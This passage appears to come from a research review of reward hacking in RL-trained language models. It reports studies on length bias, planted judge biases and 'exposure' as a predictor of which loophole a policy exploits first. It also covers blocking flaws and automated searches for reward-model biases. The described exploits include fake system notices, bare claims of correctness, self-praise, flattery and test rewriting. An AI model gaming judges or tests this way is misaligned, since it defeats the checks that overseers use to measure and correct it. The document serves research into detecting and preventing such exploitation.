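Settling whether length is a bias or part of quality would require people to rate answers in which length and content vary separately. For each prompt, a researcher could prepare four answers, one for each combination of four or eight useful facts and 100 or 200 words. If people prefer eight facts at both lengths, and don't prefer 200 words when the facts are the same, then length itself is a bias. The correction should then remove the judge's preference for the longer version of the same facts and keep its preference for more facts.

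People might instead prefer the 200-word version even though it adds no facts. The extra words might make the facts easier to understand, or they might just make the answer look thorough. Ratings can't distinguish these explanations, but a comprehension test could. If readers of the longer version understand more, the extra words are part of its quality. If they rate it higher but understand no more, they share the judge's bias, and a reward model trained on their labels will learn it.

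Existing studies each supply part of this. Hu and colleagues collected human ratings of answers that were matched in length but varied in content. Soumik padded answers while keeping their content roughly fixed, but only AI judges compared the pairs. Cai and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite test pairs so that the preferred answer was longer in one version and shorter in the other, then assumed that people's original preference still applied to both. Kim and colleagues made similar rewrites for training and used a reward model to pick the better answer.

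For questions with a checkable answer, it may be enough to require that verbosity alone never make a reward model prefer a wrong answer to a correct one. *One Bias After Another* sets this goal, which is narrower than making rewards ignore length everywhere. The goal suits mathematics because a solution can get longer or shorter and stay correct. It suits advice and explanations less well, because adding a sentence may change how complete the answer is.

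## Which surface cue a policy exploits next

Lamparth and colleagues removed a length bonus and found that the policy had become overconfident. A developer in that position can correct for confidence too, but this requires another training run. Repeating the process makes sense only if the judge eventually has no cues left worth exploiting, or if the developer can predict before training which cues matter and correct for them together. Two groups tested such predictions in 2026, one by planting biases in the judge and the other by planting bad habits in the policy.

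### Planting a bias in a rubric judge

Because real judges have several biases at once, it is hard to say when a policy started to exploit a particular one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding a known bias to a rubric judge. Their environment, CHERRL, computes

reward = rubric score + 0.5 · b,

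where b is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen cue in the answer and 0 otherwise. The four cues were particular words, a fixed layout, phrases that wish the reader well, and praise for the answer itself. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. Each run had one planted cue, which gave eight settings.

Exploitation counted as starting at the step when the full reward had diverged from the plain rubric score and the cue had become common among high-scoring answers. By this measure, the policy exploited the cue in six of the eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478.

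To explain the spread, Wang, Hao and colleagues looked at the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, and used an odds ratio to compare how often the cue appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers. If 20% of successful answers and 10% of unsuccessful ones contain the cue, the odds are 0.25 and 0.11, and their ratio is 2.25. A ratio below 1 means the cue is more common in unsuccessful answers.

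| Task | Planted cue | Odds ratio | Start of exploitation (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Good wishes | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Fixed layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each task, cues with a higher ratio always started earlier, and across all six runs the rank correlation is −0.83. A plausible reason is that training reinforces whatever successful answers contain, so a cue that correlates with success becomes more frequent. However, there were only six runs, and much of the pattern comes from self-praise, which had a low ratio and started late on both tasks.

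The odds ratio also leaves out how common the cue is. The policy never exploited good wishes when following instructions or the fixed layout when answering health questions, and Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that it produced these cues too rarely to learn from the bonus. The covariance rule for light optimization supports this. If a share p of answers contains the cue, its covariance with the reward is

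p(1 − p) · (0.5 + d),

where d is the difference in average rubric score between answers with the cue and answers without it. Raising d from −0.1 to +0.1 increases the covariance by half. Raising p from 0.1% to 10% increases it 90 times.

Once exploitation began, the cue spread quickly in every run except the fixed-layout run. The layout was probably hard for the model to write. When asked for it directly, the model produced the layout in 66% of trials, compared with at least 95% for each other cue. A larger bonus did not make the layout spread faster.

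Self-praise took the longest to appear and hurt performance the most. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise. It scored 43.2 and 44.4 after training with the other two cues that it exploited on health questions. A 300-step trial run would have revealed those two cues but missed self-praise.

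### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, made frequency part of the prediction and measured it before training. Their judges compare a policy's answer to a math problem with the correct answer. Some of these judges accept text with no mathematics in it, such as a stray punctuation mark, an opening phrase with no reasoning after it, or a bare claim to be correct. Training can reinforce such a flaw only when the policy produces it and the judge accepts it, so Lyu and colleagues define

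exposure = N · p · a,

where N is the number of answers per training step (256 in their runs), p is the share of the starting policy's answers with the flaw, and a is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. Exposure is the number of flawed answers per step that the judge can be expected to reward at the start.

Only 19 of the base model's 174,760 sampled answers contained any of the 14 kinds of flaw studied, so Lyu and colleagues introduced the flaws by fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers with some replaced by flawed ones. Each flaw made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the shares rotated across three starting policies. They then trained 1.5-billion-parameter policies with GRPO against seven judges, in 36 main runs of 300 steps.

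The policy began exploiting a flaw in 12 of those runs, and in all 12 it started with the flaw that had the highest exposure. That first flaw was also the one the judge accepts most often in 6 of the 12 runs, and the one the policy produces most often in 2.

A further six runs had only two planted flaws each, chosen so that exposure pointed to one flaw and either the judge's error rate or the policy's habits pointed to the other. Two of these runs show the arithmetic:

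| Run | Flaw | Share of answers | Accepted by the judge | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Appeal to authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 |
| A | Promise of a proof | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 |
| B | Promise of a proof | 1.40% | 90% | 3.2 |
| B | Fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.4 |

In run A, the policy first exploited the appeal to authority, although the judge was more easily fooled by the promise of a proof. In run B, it first exploited the promise of a proof, although it had produced more fake notices at the start. In all six runs, exposure correctly predicted which cue the policy exploited first.

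Exposure also roughly predicts when exploitation will begin. In the main runs, the number of steps before exploitation began was about 280 divided by the exposure. For run A, this formula predicts a start around step 85, but exploitation began at step 60. It also began somewhat earlier than predicted in the other two-flaw runs.

Higher accuracy on ordinary answers did not make a judge harder to exploit. A judge fine-tuned from another was more accurate than the original (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted the stray punctuation mark on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

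Exposure's advantage over judge error is smaller on a different test. If we pick one flaw that a policy exploited and one that it didn't, exposure ranks the exploited one higher 97% of the time, compared with 94% for judge error alone. The 12 successes also come from only three starting policies. The two-flaw runs are better evidence in this respect, because each had its own starting policy and Lyu and colleagues recorded the predictions before training.

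### Blocking one flaw

Lyu and colleagues imitated a patch by repeating four of the runs with a rule that always rejected one flaw. In two of them, the rule blocked the flaw that the judge accepted most often, but the policy exploited the same flaw as in the original run, so the patch would have been wasted effort. In the other two, the rule blocked the flaw that the policy had exploited first, and the policy switched to another.

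Exposure correctly predicted the replacement in one of those two runs. In the other, the judge accepted the predicted flaw 30% of the time, but it also accepted 26% of the policy's answers overall. The flaw therefore earned little more reward than an average answer, and the policy instead exploited the flaw ranked third by exposure.

Blocking the first flaw delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. The delay depends on how much lower the next flaw's exposure is, so fixing biases one at a time can do little to delay exploitation. By the rule of thumb above, blocking a flaw with an exposure of 4 gains only 10 steps if the next one has an exposure of 3.5, but almost 500 steps if the next one has an exposure of 0.5. A developer who measured the exposures first could block every flaw above a chosen exposure at once. In the main runs, policies exploited no flaw with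 an exposure below 1.92.

That cutoff is less safe once exploitation has begun. In six runs, the policy later began to exploit a second flaw, and in three of them that flaw's exposure at the start had been below 1.5. One was a second run with the same pair of flaws as run A. In that run, the policy began to exploit the appeal to authority at step 50 and the promise of a proof at step 70, and by step 300 the promise of a proof had replaced the appeal to authority.

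GRPO rewards an answer for scoring above its group's average. At the start, the judge accepted about 22% of the policy's answers, so answers with a flaw that it accepted 61% of the time scored well above average. As these answers filled the groups, the average approached 61% and their advantage disappeared. A flaw that the judge accepted 90% of the time could still give answers an advantage. In all six runs, the judge accepted the later flaw more often than the first one.

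Exposure on the starting policy is therefore a guide only to the first flaw the policy exploits. A developer would have to measure exposure again during training to identify the next one. In run A, the policy had stopped promising proofs in its answers by then, so that promise never became the next flaw it exploited.

### Why hard prompts matter

All the exploitation in the main runs happened on hard problems, which the base model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, flaws with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread. Lyu and colleagues also ran 12 matched pairs that differed only in difficulty. In seven of them the policy exploited a flaw only on the hard problems, and it never exploited one only on the easy problems.

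GRPO's group comparison explains much of this too. With eight answers per group, a rewarded answer gets an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q),

where q is the share of answers in the group that the judge accepts. On hard problems q was around 0.21, which gives an advantage of 1.8. On easy ones it was around 0.64, which gives 0.7. A flawed answer that fools the judge is often the only rewarded answer to a hard problem, so it has a large effect on the policy. On an easy problem it competes with several correct solutions, and a flaw that the judge accepts 61% of the time does slightly worse than an average attempt. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, which may account for some of the difference.

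The order of the prompts also matters. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied 325 coding runs in which the policy could exploit a known loophole, such as rewriting the tests. A policy that exploited the loophole more often at the start did not always come to rely on it sooner. Starting with easy problems led to earlier exploitation, possibly because it left the hard problems, which have few honest solutions to compete with the exploit, for late in training. Sampling more answers per prompt also led to earlier exploitation.

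Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to ten runs of a small model, and it predicted the median start of exploitation for a larger model under new training settings to within about 11%. Prompt orders chosen with its help roughly doubled the time before exploitation took over. These results are compatible with using exposure to rank flaws within one run, but they mean that a predicted start such as "280 divided by the exposure" holds only for the setup that produced it.

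### What a length penalty leaves behind

Nobody has published a comparable forecast for a policy trained with a length correction, but there is evidence about what such a correction misses. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute the late decline of their length-penalized policies to habits that length doesn't capture, such as excessive caution. The penalty still made training steadier than ordinary PPO, where win rates against the starting models fell sharply late in training.

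Their own method penalizes changes in a measure of activity in the policy's last layer, rather than targeting a named cue. This measure rose during training, and rose most in answers that GPT-4 flagged as exploiting the reward. With Llama 3 8B on general requests, GPT-4 preferred this method's answers in 68% of comparisons with ordinary PPO and PPO's answers in 12%. Against PPO with a length penalty, the figures were 58% and 16%. Judging roughly by these margins, the length penalty closed only about a quarter of the gap between ordinary PPO and this method. Some of the remaining gap may reflect better training rather than less exploitation.

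### Searching for unknown cues

Exposure can rank only the flaws on a developer's list. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) describes a search that needs neither a list nor access to the reward model's internals. A language model reads sampled answers with their scores and proposes attributes that might raise the score. Other language models then rewrite answers to add or remove each attribute while changing as little else as possible. The search keeps attributes that raise the reward model's score but make answers worse according to an independent judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and proposes variations on them.

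A search across 20 topics produced 17 candidates for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Llama reward model, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. On new prompts, 10 of the 17 passed a strict statistical test both for being favored by the reward model and for being disfavored by the judge.

Some of the findings would be hard to guess, such as the reward model giving higher scores to answers about politics when they had extra spaces between the words. The search started from a typo in one sampled answer and moved through spelling mistakes and repeated words before it reached extra spaces. More worryingly, when users asked about events that never happened, adding invented details raised the score by 2.5 points on average, although the judge preferred the invented version only 16% of the time. The reward model also favored bold type on a broad mix of prompts, but it favored lists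 only on requests for how-to guides.

The search is incomplete, since it found candidates in only 7 of the 20 topics. In a test with planted biases, it worked best when a fair share of the sampled answers had the attribute and a fair share did not, and it often missed rare attributes. These misses matter for predicting which cues take over later, but they matter less for predicting which cue a policy exploits first, because a policy also learns slowly from a cue it rarely produces.

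Other tools also look for unknown preferences. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, extracted interpretable features from more than 27,000 pairs of answers and used them to predict the verdicts of three prompted judges. *RewardExplainer* (2026) derived six possible exploits from 50 pairs scored by one reward model, then used those exploits to build training data that made reward models more robust.

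All these searches examine only the judge. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy acknowledge that a policy may never learn some of the biases they found, because its answers are so unlikely to contain the relevant attributes. Triple spacing is a likely example. A policy can also learn a weaker version of a strong bias. In *Behavioral Canaries* (2026), a reward model had a strong planted preference that applied only when a document contained a trigger, and the trained policy showed it at about 17% to 23% of the reward model's strength. To predict from an audit which biases a policy will exploit, a developer would also have to count how often the starting policy produces each attribute.

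### From yes-or-no flaws to gradual cues

The flaws in these experiments are either present or absent, whereas confidence, warmth and formatting vary by degree, and nearly every answer has some of each. Even CHERRL's tone cue was a yes-or-no check for good wishes. The flaws that Lyu and colleagues studied are also far cruder than style. A newer judge with 27 billion parameters accepted each of the 14 on at most 1.5% of problems, so they didn't train a policy against it.

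In theory, the prediction carries over. For a rare flaw, the covariance with the judge's verdict is close to p · (a − q), where q is again the judge's overall acceptance rate. Lyu and colleagues found that a score of this form identified the first exploited flaw in all 12 main runs and all six two-flaw runs. For a gradual cue unrelated to the rest of the reward, the covariance is the judge's bonus per unit of the cue times the cue's variance. A developer could measure several cues on the starting policy's answers, calculate each cue's within-prompt covariance with the corrected reward, and compare them in standard deviations. The cue with the largest value should grow first.

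It may not grow most in the end. Suppose that confidence, rated from 1 to 10, averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and that the judge adds 0.1 points for each point of confidence. It also adds 0.3 points for a flattering opening, which 1% of answers have. If the two cues are unrelated to each other and to quality, the formula for the best policy gives:

| | Before training | Light optimization (β = 0.5) | Hard optimization (β = 0.05) |
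|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 5.0 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| Answers with a flattering opening | 1% | 1.8% | 80% |

Under light optimization, the starting covariances correctly predict that the policy will exploit confidence. Under hard optimization, most answers instead open with flattery, which was so rare at the start that a developer would hardly have noticed it. As in the later takeovers, a cue that is rare at first but earns a large reward can matter more as training goes on.

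GRPO usually divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group, so correcting one cue can strengthen the incentive to exploit the others. In the earlier example with two negatively correlated cues, the length correction lowers the standard deviation from 0.87 to 0.6, which raises the judge's rescaled bonus for confidence from 0.69 (0.6/0.87) to 1 (0.6/0.6). A developer should therefore calculate the covariances on the corrected and rescaled reward.

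The closest experiment with gradual cues is by Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, who predict the result of training on a new reward from policies already trained on other rewards. If the new reward is a·r₁ + b·r₂, and policies π₁ and π₂ are the best ones for r₁ and r₂ with the same β, the best policy for the new reward is

π ∝ π_ref · (π₁/π_ref)^a · (π₂/π_ref)^b.

This follows from the exponential formula because adding rewards multiplies their exponentials. On math problems with a reward for both correctness and length, the combined policy came within 1.3 percentage points of the trained policy's accuracy and within 15 tokens of its average length.

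The method also works for some rewards that are not combinations of the old ones. Hamidieh and colleagues left out each of 50 trained policies in turn and predicted it from others in its group. The rewards included formality, readability and variety of vocabulary. Before each prediction, they scored how well the existing policies covered the new reward. Of the 23 predictions with good coverage, 3 failed badly, compared with 15 of the other 27.

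In one group of 20 policies, the changes from training varied along about half as many effective directions as the rewards did. If this also holds for the biases of real judges, developers might have fewer distinct habits to watch for than a long list of biases suggests. But these were small models, mostly with 0.6 billion parameters, and they learned cues that were explicitly rewarded. Hamidieh and colleagues have not tested whether the method predicts unintended effects, such as a rise in confidence after a length correction.

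A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could correct a real judge's scores for length, then rank confidence, flattery and formatting by their covariance with the corrected score, and record the ranking before training several policies. They would need to repeat the measurements during training, because the first cue to grow may not be the most harmful.
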